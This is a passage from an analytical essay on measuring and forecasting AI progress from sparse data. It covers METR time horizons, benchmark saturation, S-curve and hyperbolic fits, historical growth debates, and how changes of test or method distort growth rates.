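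Missing cases bias the record in the opposite direction. METR warns readers not to treat its list of time horizons as a complete record of the most capable models, because its staff have limited capacity and tend to prioritize models that matter for judging the risks of autonomous AI. In 2026 its page named Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a published time horizon. If one of these would have set a record, the series stays flat for longer than it should and then jumps when METR measures a later model.

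METR also waits until a model is public before it publishes a result. Its series shows what the companies had released by each date, which may be less than they had built, and Anthropic's trend for its own models raises the same question of whether unreleased ones should count. A constant delay between building and release would not change the measured growth rate, because it makes every point later by the same amount, but a changing delay would. If the delay grew from three months to nine over a four-year record, progress that took 42 months inside the companies would appear to take 48, and a true doubling time of about 6.1 months would look like 7.

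### Reporting every pair, and fixing the rule first

Reporting the result for every possible start and end date prevents anyone from choosing only the convenient ones. Bahlai and colleagues did this for the fireflies, and with three or four snapshots the results fit in a short table. Their spread shows how much the conclusion depends on the dates. It is not a confidence interval, because the comparisons share data. For example, if GPT-3's figure is too high, growth will look too fast in the first row of the compute table and too slow in the second.

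Researchers can also commit to a rule before they see the results. The thesis *Working with large-scale population trend data in ecology and conservation* includes a plan, written before the analysis, for testing whether nature reserves help waterbirds. It was meant to prevent data dredging, which means searching a large dataset until some pattern turns up. An AI forecaster could likewise decide in advance to compare the newest model from each of several named companies every January, and to list any that nobody had tested. The rule has to cover both which models count and which dates are used, since a free choice of either can produce the desired trend.

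If the sites change from one survey to the next, a difference between the surveys may only reflect the change of sites. The river study therefore accepted only records from the same site, sampled in the same season with consistent methods. Where a country had started to identify animals more finely partway through a record, the researchers used the coarser categories for all years. AI evaluators are in some ways better placed than ecologists to measure the same cases repeatedly, because they can store an old model unchanged and run it again on a new test.

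But following a fixed set of cases can miss new ones. Fournier and colleagues cite an earlier observation that researchers who return only to known amphibian populations can record local extinctions but will not find new colonies. *Experimenting with the past to improve environmental monitoring programs* raises the possibility of birds that move between nesting patches from year to year, so that the count at one patch could fall while the total held steady. Someone who had followed only the companies that led AI in 2019 could also have missed the arrival of a new leader. The selection rule needs to include a way to add new cases. If an existing record has a suspect starting point, removing the first few years and recalculating, as Fournier and colleagues did, gives a rough check on how much the start matters.

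### Where technology differs from animal counts

The minimum periods from ecology do not apply to AI. The biodiversity trends in these studies are often under 2% a year, whereas a quantity that doubles every seven months more than triples in a year. In White's analysis, steeper trends take fewer years to detect, so four years could be enough to show the direction of AI progress even where ten are too few for a bird population. In both fields, the rate is harder to estimate than the direction.

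Populations whose records begin at a peak often decline afterwards, partly because crowding leaves them short of food or space. The best AI systems, by contrast, rarely get worse, because their makers can keep using whatever worked. Regression to the mean still applies to measurement errors in technological data and to temporary bursts of spending, but the technology itself usually has no stable level to return to.

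The error rates are also averages over hundreds of populations. When 73% of thinned river records show the right direction, that is a fair guide to the odds for the next river of the same kind. AI has no group of comparable technologies from which to calculate such odds.

The thinning experiments also do not test whether a trend continues. White reports that Keith and colleagues examined this in the same collection of vertebrate records and found that, for many species other than birds, a past decline predicted a later increase better than it predicted further decline.

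## What a straight line between snapshots hides

Two exact snapshots give the average growth rate between their dates, but not how much the rate varied. The accuracy of any interpolation or extrapolation depends on that variation.

### How far the truth can lie from the line

Let $f(t)$ be the true value in doublings on a logarithmic scale, and suppose the growth rate never changes by more than $M$ doublings a year per year. In other words, the second derivative of $f$, which measures its curvature, is at most $M$ in size. Draw a straight line $L(t)$ through two exact snapshots at $t_1$ and $t_2$, which are $d$ years apart. The gap between the curve and the line is

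$$f(t)-L(t) = \tfrac12 f''(\tau)\,(t-t_1)(t-t_2),$$

where $\tau$ is some date in the period that covers $t$ and both snapshots. Between the snapshots, the product of the two distances is largest halfway, where each is $d/2$. The error of an interpolation is therefore at most $Md^2/8$. At $h$ years after the last snapshot the distances are $h$ and $d+h$, so the error of an extrapolation is at most $Mh(d+h)/2$.

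If snapshots are four years apart and the growth rate changes by at most $M = 0.25$ doublings per year each year, an interpolated value is wrong by at most half a doubling, or a factor of 1.4. Extending the same line four years past the last snapshot could give a forecast that is wrong by four doublings, or a factor of 16. For any spacing, the worst-case error in doublings is eight times as large for a forecast one full interval ahead as for interpolation within the last interval.

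Closer snapshots help much more with interpolation than with forecasting. Halving the spacing to two years cuts the largest interpolation error to a quarter, but the four-year forecast could still be wrong by up to three doublings. Even if the forecaster knew the current growth rate exactly, the forecast could be wrong by up to two. Closer snapshots also magnify the effect of measurement error on the forecast. If each reading's error has a standard deviation of half a doubling, the resulting error in the four-year forecast has a standard deviation of 1.1 doublings when the snapshots are four years apart and 1.8 when they are two years apart.

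The hard part of using these bounds is finding $M$. Snapshots can show that the growth rate must have changed by at least some amount, but they cannot rule out larger changes, because a curve can bend sharply and bend back between any two readings. If Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 are right, $M$ was at least 1.4 at some point between 2019 and 2023. With that $M$, the bound on a forecast for four years after GPT-4 is more than 22 doublings, a factor of several million. To get a useful bound, forecasters need some outside reason to think that growth changes slowly, such as a limit on how fast companies can build data centres.

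### Detecting a bend with three snapshots

A third snapshot allows a simple test for curvature. If the three are equally spaced, subtract the first change from the second:

$$D = (y_3-y_2)-(y_2-y_1) = y_3-2y_2+y_1.$$

The second difference, $D$, is the number of extra doublings in the second interval compared with the first, and it is zero if growth was steady. $D$ counts the middle reading twice, which multiplies that reading's error variance by four. If the three readings have independent errors with standard deviation $s$, the variance of $D$ is $(1+4+1)s^2 = 6s^2$.

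Suppose each reading is within a factor of two of the true value 95% of the time. The 95% range for one reading is then one doubling either way, and the range for $D$ is $\sqrt6$, or about 2.4, doublings either way. An acceleration smaller than that cannot be distinguished from measurement error. If a quantity grew eightfold in the first interval, anything from 1.5-fold to 44-fold growth in the second would be consistent with steady growth. A true acceleration of 2.4 doublings would be detected only half the time, and it would have to be about 3.5 doublings to be detected 80% of the time.

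An undetected bend of this size can cause large forecast errors. If the acceleration continues, a line through the last two snapshots will be off by 2.4 doublings (a factor of more than 5) one interval ahead and by a factor of about 160 two intervals ahead.

The middle snapshot has the most weight in this test, although it has none in the slope. A fourth reading is therefore most useful as a repeat of the middle one, which lowers the threshold from 2.4 doublings to 2.0, while a repeat at either end lowers it only to 2.3. Longer spacing helps more, because under constant acceleration $D$ grows with the square of the spacing. With yearly readings, the test can detect only changes in the growth rate of at least 2.4 doublings per year per year. With readings four years apart, it can detect changes as small as 0.15.

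### Exponential growth, an S-curve or an explosion

Even a bend far too small for this test can change the forecast a great deal, depending on which curve the forecaster fits. Suppose three equally spaced readings are 1, 10 and 100. They lie exactly on an exponential curve, which gives 1,000 for the next. But many things that grow eventually run into a limit, and the usual curve for this is the logistic, the simplest S-curve. Its growth rate falls as its level $y$ rises, and reaches zero at a ceiling $K$:

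$$\frac{1}{y}\frac{dy}{dt} = r\left(1-\frac{y}{K}\right).$$

While $y$ is small compared with $K$, the bracket is close to one and growth is almost exponential at rate $r$.

If the third reading is 95 instead, we can fit a logistic through the three points using their reciprocals, because the reciprocal of a logistic approaches $1/K$ in steps that shrink by a constant ratio. The reciprocals are 1, 0.1 and 0.01053, so the steps are 0.9 and 0.0895, a ratio of 0.0994. The next step is 0.0089, which lowers the reciprocal to 0.00163 and gives a forecast of 613. Subtracting all the later steps as well leaves a final reciprocal of 0.00065, or a ceiling of about 1,540.

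| Third reading | Ceiling | Next reading |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 730 | 429 |
| 95 | 1,540 | 613 |
| 100 | none | 1,000 |
| 105 | none | 2,335 |

With a third reading of 105, the equation fits only if $K$ is negative. The growth rate then rises with the level, and the curve goes to infinity between the fourth reading and the fifth. A difference of 15 in one reading is enough to change the forecast from levelling off to growth without limit. Even if every reading were accurate to within 5%, the second difference could not distinguish a third reading of 90 from steady exponential growth.

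The ceilings in the table are unreliable because the readings cover only about 6% of the curve if the ceiling is 1,540, or 12% if it is 730. In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Debecker and Modis (1994) made some 35,000 fits to simulated data to measure how the uncertainty depends on this coverage. Their rule of thumb is that data covering at least half of the S-curve, with each point accurate to better than 10%, give the ceiling to within 20% with 90% confidence. A forecaster can't easily check whether the data cover half of the curve, because that requires knowing the ceiling.

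Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, repeated the rule with 95% confidence. He also warned, from 22 years of fitting such curves, that fitting programs tend to make the curve flatten as early and as low as the data allow, and that noisier data make this worse. To compensate, he fitted each series several times with different weights on the data points and kept the highest reasonable ceiling. His forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later. He replied to critics that this was within the expected error, which is true, but the error was also in the direction he had warned about.

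Modis therefore wanted a reason to expect an S-curve before fitting one, namely something that can multiply and a limited niche for it to fill. Even then, the choice of what to count matters. His fits to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and to its cumulative revenue gave dramatically different forecasts. He preferred the cumulative version because he thought of Microsoft as filling a niche that might be half full, a judgement about the company that he could not get from the revenue figures.

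### Jumps and breaks

The formulas above assume that growth changes gradually. No finite $M$ applies to a sudden jump, and an interpolated value for a date just before or after the jump can be wrong by almost the jump's full size. If a quantity grows by half a doubling a year and also jumps by four doublings during a four-year gap, the snapshots at either end differ by six doublings. A straight line between them suggests steady growth of 1.5 doublings a year, three times the normal rate.

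An earlier snapshot shows that something changed, but not what. Suppose the readings in years 0, 4 and 8 are 0, 2 and 8 doublings above the starting level. The second interval has four more doublings than the first, too large a difference to be measurement error if each reading is accurate to within a factor of two. At least three explanations fit the readings exactly.

| What happened after year 4 | Value in year 12, compared with the start |
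|---|---|
| One jump of four doublings, then growth at the old rate | 1,000 times |
| A lasting break, with the growth rate tripled | 16,000 times |
| Continuous acceleration, each interval adding four more doublings than the last | 260,000 times |

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, studied how often technologies have jumped in the past to learn how likely abrupt progress in AI might be. The researchers first calculate the average rate of progress between the first and last points of an earlier stretch of the record (AI Impacts, 2019). They then work out how many years of progress at that rate the next data point represents, and subtract the years that actually passed. In the example above, six doublings would have taken 12 years at the old rate but took four, so the reading is eight years ahead of trend. By this measure, a century without progress followed by a century's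 worth at once does not count as a discontinuity.

This calculation gives eight years for all three explanations in the table because it uses only the readings at the ends of the gap. To call the change abrupt, a researcher needs readings from shortly before and after it. Sparse records can therefore make a gradual speed-up look like a jump, or hide a real jump that follows a long period of slow progress.

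*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 37 technological trends. Ten events each clearly added more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and five more clearly added between ten and a hundred years. A further 48 departed from the best-guess trend by at least ten years but were less robust. These counts don't give the odds for a typical technology, because the researchers began with cases that people had suggested as possible discontinuities. *A prior for technological discontinuities* makes a rough estimate from 12 big discontinuities in 50 technologies. It assumes that a third of them would pass AI Impacts' strictest test, which gives 4 in 50, and cautions that even this may be too high. Large jumps therefore seem uncommon in any one technology, but common enough that a forecaster with two snapshots should check whether one happened between them.

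### The dispute over long-run growth

Economists and forecasters have argued over whether humanity's growth, the longest growth record available, shows a break or continuous acceleration. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) uses 38 estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. Only 11 are from before AD 1, and the first two are 700,000 years apart.

Kremer's theory has two parts. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once someone has had it, so technology improves at a rate proportional to population. And for most of history, population grew only as far as technology allowed. Together these make the growth rate of population proportional to population itself:

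$$\frac{1}{p}\frac{dp}{dt} = c\,p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p(t) = \frac{p_0}{1-c\,p_0\,t}.$$

This is hyperbolic growth, the same kind of curve as the one through 1, 10 and 105. It reaches infinity at the finite time $t = 1/(c\,p_0)$. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted such a curve to population and, apparently as a joke, gave Friday 13 November 2026 as the date it would reach infinity. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968. Kremer attributed the later slowdown to rising incomes, since richer families have fewer children.

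Kremer found that population was a strong predictor of its own growth rate. By the estimates, population grew by an average of 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and 0.073% from AD 1 to 1600, so growth seems to have sped up well before the Industrial Revolution. He also had evidence that did not depend on these dates. Rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania around 10,000 BC. By 1500 their levels of technology ranked in the same order as their land areas, as the theory predicts if larger regions started with more people. A random ordering would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching, although four regions are a small sample and differed in much besides size.

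*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) extended the approach to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BC to 2019. In its model, the growth rate rises with output raised to a power, and random shocks feed into later growth. A power of zero would mean exponential growth, and a power of one would match Kremer's equation. Roodman estimated about 0.55, which still leads to infinite output at a finite date. Starting from 2019, the fitted model gives a median date of 2047, and the 95% confidence range for that median is 16 years either way. Both figures assume the model has the right form.

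Roodman's own check suggests that his model does not fit the data well. He fitted it to the data up to each date and compared the next value with simulated futures. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, while the four values since 1990 were all low. If the model were right, output at any three given dates would all be that high about one time in a thousand. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth had broken with the past. He did not expect output to become infinite, as the model projects, and took that projection as a sign that the economy's long-run path is unstable.

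In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) objected that Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted three exponential periods (hunting, farming and industry) to much the same record, and noted in a later version that Kremer's source for the years before 10,000 BC cited no sources of its own. Roodman's first output figure, $1.6 billion, is an estimated population of 4 million multiplied by a subsistence income of $400, so any error in the population estimate carries over to it.

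Most of Kremer's figures up to 1900 come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." The apparent speed-up before 1600 depends heavily on their estimate of 170 million people in AD 1. If the true number was 277 million, growth was equally fast before and after that date. If the comparison ends in 1500 instead, the figure needed is 231 million, 36% above the estimate. McEvedy and Jones preferred a low figure for AD 1 partly because it suited the rising curve they believed population had followed. Kremer argued that their assumptions would, if anything, favour constant growth and so count against his theory. He also pointed out that early growth rates were so close to zero that even large proportional errors are tiny in absolute terms. This supports the contrast between ancient and modern growth, but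 it doesn't show whether growth sped up between 10,000 BC and 1600, when all the rates were tiny.

Garfinkel's alternative was a single transition around the Industrial Revolution. When he fitted a curve like Roodman's to population up to 1700, he found a power between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes steady exponential growth. He gave this result little weight because the data were so poor, but it shows how much the evidence for acceleration depends on the last few centuries. A hyperbola is often the simplest curve that fits a series whose growth rate has recently risen, but he suspected that such rises are usually one-off changes.

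Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too noisy to use. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate carried back would imply 13,000-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But if the figure for AD 1 was wrong and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives 100-fold growth, which is much more plausible. Discarding the bad data therefore removed one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration. Christiano still preferred that explanation because the three-exponential model needs more parameters and fits the better data since 1500 very badly. Garfinkel answered that a transition spreading from country to country would not look like a neat sum of exponentials, and that global figures were partly guesswork even after 1500.

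Roodman replied that any curve fits any data if the gaps between them can be called noise, so a claim that a curve fits has to specify what the noise should look like. When the curve is wrong, the data tend to fall on the same side of it for several dates in a row, as they did in his own model. He agreed that growth may have accelerated in episodes. But he thought Garfinkel had focused too much on whether the power was one, since any power above zero leads to infinity, and Garfinkel accepted this.

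They also disagreed about how to use evidence from outside the series. Garfinkel noted that the Industrial Revolution began in Britain, although China was similarly advanced and had about 30 times as many people. Kremer's theory does not predict that the largest country will lead, because countries in contact share ideas, but it also does not explain why Britain led. Holden Karnofsky had relied on the accelerating pattern in his own arguments, but in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* he called the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit. The economic historian Timothy Guinnane criticized studies that rely on the atlas more harshly, telling the Long Now Foundation that "econometric analysis of guesses is not going to lead to the truth."

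On the time series alone, Guinnane's criticism seems right for the period before 1500, where a plausible error in one figure could change the answer. The choice of curve affects the forecast of when growth will speed up again more than whether it will. Hanson's separate periods also led him to expect very large changes within a century. Garfinkel thought that, on a simple count, two past jumps in the growth rate would make another more likely than not, though less likely than a hyperbola implies. But counting jumps doesn't give a date comparable to Roodman's 2047.

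## Uneven scales and tests that run out of difficulty

AI ability has no agreed unit, unlike population, which historians count in people even when they disagree about how many were alive in AD 1. The usual measures of AI ability are test scores, which can rise at a changing rate even when the underlying ability grows steadily.

### How a percentage score bends a steady trend

A score can't go below 0% or above 100%, so it moves slowly near both ends and quickly in the middle. The logistic function gives the simplest curve of this kind. If a model's ability is $\theta$ and a test's difficulty is $\delta$, in the same units, the expected share of correct answers is

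$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)}}.$$

In the table below, a leading model's ability rises by exactly one unit a year, and a rival is always one year behind.

| Year | Leader's ability minus difficulty | Leader's score | Rival's score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 12% | 5% | 7 |
| 1 | −1 | 27% | 12% | 15 |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 27% | 23 |
| 3 | 1 | 73% | 50% | 23 |
| 4 | 2 | 88% | 73% | 15 |
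| 5 | 3 | 95% | 88% | 7 |
| 6 | 4 | 98% | 95% | 3 |

Snapshots of the leader in years 2, 4 and 6 show a sharp slowdown. Those from years 0, 2 and 4 lie on a straight line that would reach 126% in year 6. The rival seems to have almost caught up by year 6, but it is still a full year behind.

If the logistic curve is right, converting each score to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, recovers the equal yearly steps, but it magnifies errors near 0% and 100%. On a test of 100 questions, a score of 50% has a standard error of 5 points, or 0.2 units of ability. At 98% the standard error is only 1.4 points, but that is 0.7 units. With independent errors, the one-unit gap between leader and rival is more than three times its standard error in year 3, but barely larger than its standard error in year 6. No change of scale can undo this ceiling effect, the loss of information when a test is too easy to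 tell strong performers apart.

Even when scores are far from the ceiling, which of two trends looks faster can depend on the scale. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for coding agents on the company's own research tasks. From March to October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. The gains are almost equal in percentage points (23 and 22), but in log-odds they are 1.05 and 1.28, so progress looks faster on the longer tasks on that scale.

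### American and Chinese models on MMLU

Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from history to genetics. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so Lee puts the ceiling, the highest score a model can get without cheating, at around 93%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. The gain fell from 2.3 points to 1.5, so progress appears to have slowed. In log-odds, however, the size of each gain depends heavily on the ceiling, which nobody knows exactly. If 25% counts as zero and 93% as full marks, the gains are 0.47 and 0.45, and the slowdown almost disappears. With a ceiling of 100%, they are 0.22 and 0.17.

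In Stanford University's AI Index Report for 2025, the lead of the best American models over the best Chinese models on MMLU fell from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 at the end of 2024. Part of that fall would have happened even if the Chinese models had not caught up. If the American score rose from 86% to 90% and the gap stayed the same in log-odds, calculated with a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 93%, the lead would still shrink to about 10 points.

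The ceiling can't plausibly explain the rest, so Chinese developers probably did narrow the gap. But a gap of 0.3 points does not show that they had caught up. Leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%, a range that Lee considers narrow enough for the differences to be noise. On MMMU, a test with images on which the models were further from full marks, the Index found that the gap fell only from 13.5 points to 8.1.

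The Index also used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between the answers of two unnamed models. These ratings have no maximum. The American lead fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. These percentages mean little because the ratings have no true zero. In points, the lead fell from roughly 100 to just over 20, so people preferred the American model about 64% of the time at first and 53% later. The gap did narrow, but at the end of 2026 the strongest public models were American, and the best Chinese models with published weights were some months behind.

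### The argument that capability has no interval scale

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that this problem affects every measure of AI ability. To say that progress has sped up, a forecaster needs an interval scale, on which one unit means the same amount everywhere, as a degree Celsius does. To say that one system is "twice as capable" as another, the forecaster also needs a true zero, which Celsius lacks, so 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C.

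A test score has to reflect the skill being tested, and that skill has to reflect the ability people care about. Rough links are enough to rank models, but both links would have to be nearly exact to show how much better one model is than another. Similarly, a pupil who scores 6 out of 10 in maths is probably better at maths than one who scores 4, but not necessarily 50% better.

If we know only the order of the readings, we can tell the direction of change but not whether it is speeding up or slowing down. Suppose yearly readings are 2, 4 and 8. The steps between them grow on an ordinary scale but are equal on a logarithmic one. Taking logarithms to base 2 a second time gives steps of 1 and 0.58, which looks like a slowdown. All three scales put the readings in the same order. Lewis thinks that AI's two best-known charts differ in much this way. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which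 combines many tests into one score per model, rises in a nearly straight line, while METR's time horizons curve upwards. On METR's tasks, each additional 6% of the total score corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon.

Treating minutes as an even measure of ability leads to odd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. Measured in minutes, that single update was a bigger advance than everything in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5. Similarly, METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as its contractors on tasks taken from METR's code, but few people would call them ten times as able. Lewis suggests that the time people need rises exponentially with difficulty. If so, the logarithm of the time horizon is closer to an even scale of ability, and exponential growth in minutes represents roughly steady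 progress.

The argument seems right about capability in general, but many claims about progress still hold. METR's time horizons did double about every seven months on a set of tasks, whatever that implies about ability. Time lags also stay the same on any scale that keeps scores in the same order. If one country's best model reaches in September the score that another's reached in January, the lag on that test is eight months. Lewis also accepts that people can rank very unequal gaps without a unit. For example, the United States is further from North Korea in democracy than it is from Iceland. A large enough change in the pace of AI progress might be visible in the same way.

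### Scales anchored in time, prediction or money

One response is to measure ability in a unit from outside the test. METR's time horizons use human working time, which has a true zero. Nguyen and Fithian checked whether multiplying human time by the same factor always adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Using results for 26 models on 228 of METR's tasks, they estimated each task's difficulty from its human time and how often the models solved it. Difficulty rose fairly evenly with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A growth rate calculated across the 2-to-30-minute range will exaggerate the gain in ability.

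Human time is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's and Google's data on their own research work show far shorter horizons than METR's tasks suggest, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, models are improving more slowly on real work than on METR's tasks.

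A forecaster can also choose between scales by how well they predict results. Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted their curve to four fifths of the task families and predicted success on the rest. The curve did better than a straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Similarly, chess ratings switched from a bell-curve formula to a logistic one because weaker players beat stronger ones more often than the original formula predicted. Lewis doubts that AI data can often settle which scale is better. For the ECI, a logistic curve and a straight line cut off at both ends fitted about equally well. Even a scale that predicted test answers perfectly would still measure only performance on test questions.

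Lewis considers money the least bad measure, because it is closest to what people care about. METR has tried a version of this, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI and a human would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI would achieve more. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, in which the goal was to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR's very uncertain estimate is that human contributors spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, each given up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300.

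Dollars have even units, but a result measured in dollars depends on prices as well as ability. If the cost of running a model halved, its expenditure horizon would tend to rise even if the model did not change. The benefits of an ability can also arrive long after the ability itself. Time horizons rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies of software engineers found effects on productivity ranging from about −20% to +20%, with many caveats.

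### METR's study of its own choices

A time horizon also depends on how researchers fit the curve. In March 2026 METR published a study of how much its estimates would change under other reasonable choices. Its roughly 230 tasks ranged from one second to more than 20 hours of human work, and none exceeded 30 hours. Opus 4.6 then had the longest time horizon and was closest to the top of that range, so its estimate depended most on these choices.

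| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% time horizon of recent models |
|---|---|
| Correcting the regularisation mistake | up to 20% lower |
| Using other reasonable curves | up to 35% lower |
| Leaving out the publicly available tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, little change for most others |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower |
| Allowing for errors in task lengths | perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |

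The mistake was a penalty in the fitting program that made every curve too shallow. It tended to raise the time horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones, so it made growth look slightly too fast.

Fitting a logistic curve can also lower a model's estimated time horizon when its results improve. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks. A steep curve assigns these failures almost no probability, so the fit becomes shallower to allow for them. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the steeper curve crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

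The errors in task lengths are subject to regression to the mean. Some of the longest tasks probably look longer than they are because the people who timed them were unusually slow, or because someone guessed too high. This tends to inflate the estimated time horizons of the best models.

These reductions overlap, so they can't be added together. METR found that reasonable choices generally left the estimates inside its published intervals, and considered the selection of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty, often a factor of two either way. The choices matter less for a growth rate measured over a longer span. Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, nearly three years apart, the time horizon grew from about 4 minutes to 719 minutes, or about 7.5 doublings. A 35% cut to the later figure removes 0.6 doublings, or about 8% of the growth. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, a few months apart, the time horizon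 grew by 1.3 doublings, so the same cut to Opus 4.6 alone would remove almost half.

*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, supports the same conclusion. It allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including their failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could move the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The analysis could not rule out that METR's harder tasks had stronger human testers, which would also affect the doubling time.

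By May 2026 METR was running out of tasks hard enough to measure the newest models. It estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on those tasks. That interval lies entirely within the interval for Opus 4.6, which runs from 5 to 66 hours. Both models attempted largely the same tasks, so their estimates share some errors. Their order may therefore be clearer than the overlap suggests, though the size of the gap between them is not. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the Opus 4.6 estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

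Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that the tasks are too easy only if the standard is 50% success, and that they still leave plenty of room for improvement at 80%. Using the 80% standard is a sensible way to extend the record, although METR found that fitting other reasonable curves could double the estimates of recent 80% horizons. Longer tasks would help more, but they are expensive. Lee calculated that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

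### From near zero to near full marks

Some tests have gone from almost unsolved to almost fully solved in about a year. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. If the log-odds had risen steadily over those 14 months, the score would have been between 10% and 90% for only about nine months, so annual snapshots could have missed that range.

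Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test from the ARC Prize Foundation, rose even faster. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. A forecaster who checked every December would have found no such test in 2025 and a perfect score in 2026. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3%, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 79%, so whether the test still has room to measure progress also depends on the setup.

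Two scores at opposite ends of a test's range give only a minimum for the change in ability. Suppose a model gets none of 50 questions right one year and its successor gets all 50 the next. The first model's true success rate could be as high as 6% and the second's as low as 94%, so the log-odds of success rose by at least about 5.5. The scores put no upper limit on the rise and don't show whether it happened gradually or with a single release.

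A test can also saturate rapidly without a jump in ability. If all its questions are about equally hard for AI, steady progress will take models from nearly none right to nearly all right in a short time. A test with a wide range of difficulty saturates more slowly. Lee reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, rose from 13.4% at the test's release in early 2025 to 44.7% in April 2026. Both scores are far enough from 0% and 100% to give a usable rate of change for that test.

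For a narrow test, the date when a model first passes 50% is more informative than scores taken a year apart, but finding that date requires frequent testing. If scores had risen at a steady pace, testing every two months would have given four or five readings of FrontierMath Tier 4 between 10% and 90%.

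## When the data source changes between snapshots

Researchers have to replace a saturated test with a harder one, so a long record of AI progress usually comes from several tests. A splice joins series measured in different ways into a single series. If the new method gives systematically higher or lower values than the old one, the difference will look like growth or decline.

### What a change of method does to a growth rate

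Suppose the true values are $y_1$ and $y_2$, measured $T$ years apart, and a change of method multiplies only the later one by $f$. The growth rate, in doublings a year, comes out as

$$\frac{\log_2(f\,y_2/y_1)}{T} = \frac{\log_2(y_2/y_1)}{T} + \frac{\log_2 f}{T}.$$

The last term is the splice error. If a quantity really doubles every year and the new method gives values twice as high as the old one, a four-year comparison across the switch shows 1.25 doublings a year, or a doubling time of 9.6 months. A one-year comparison shows a doubling time of six months. An error that multiplies both values by the same factor $f$ cancels out, so using a biased method throughout can measure growth better than switching to an accurate one halfway.

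Like independent measurement error, the splice error shrinks as the span grows, but extra snapshots can increase it. If a forecaster has many evenly spaced snapshots and the method changes halfway through, every value in the second half is off by the same amount, and a least-squares line tilts to fit the step. The error in the fitted growth rate is then $1.5\log_2(f)/T$, 50% larger than in the two-point comparison.

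### METR's January 2026 revision

In January 2026 METR changed both its tasks and the software that runs them. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the definition or human completion time of 53 others. That raised the total from 170 to 228 and left 102 of the original tasks unchanged. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models on its old list, including these seven.

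| Model | Old tasks (minutes) | New tasks (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

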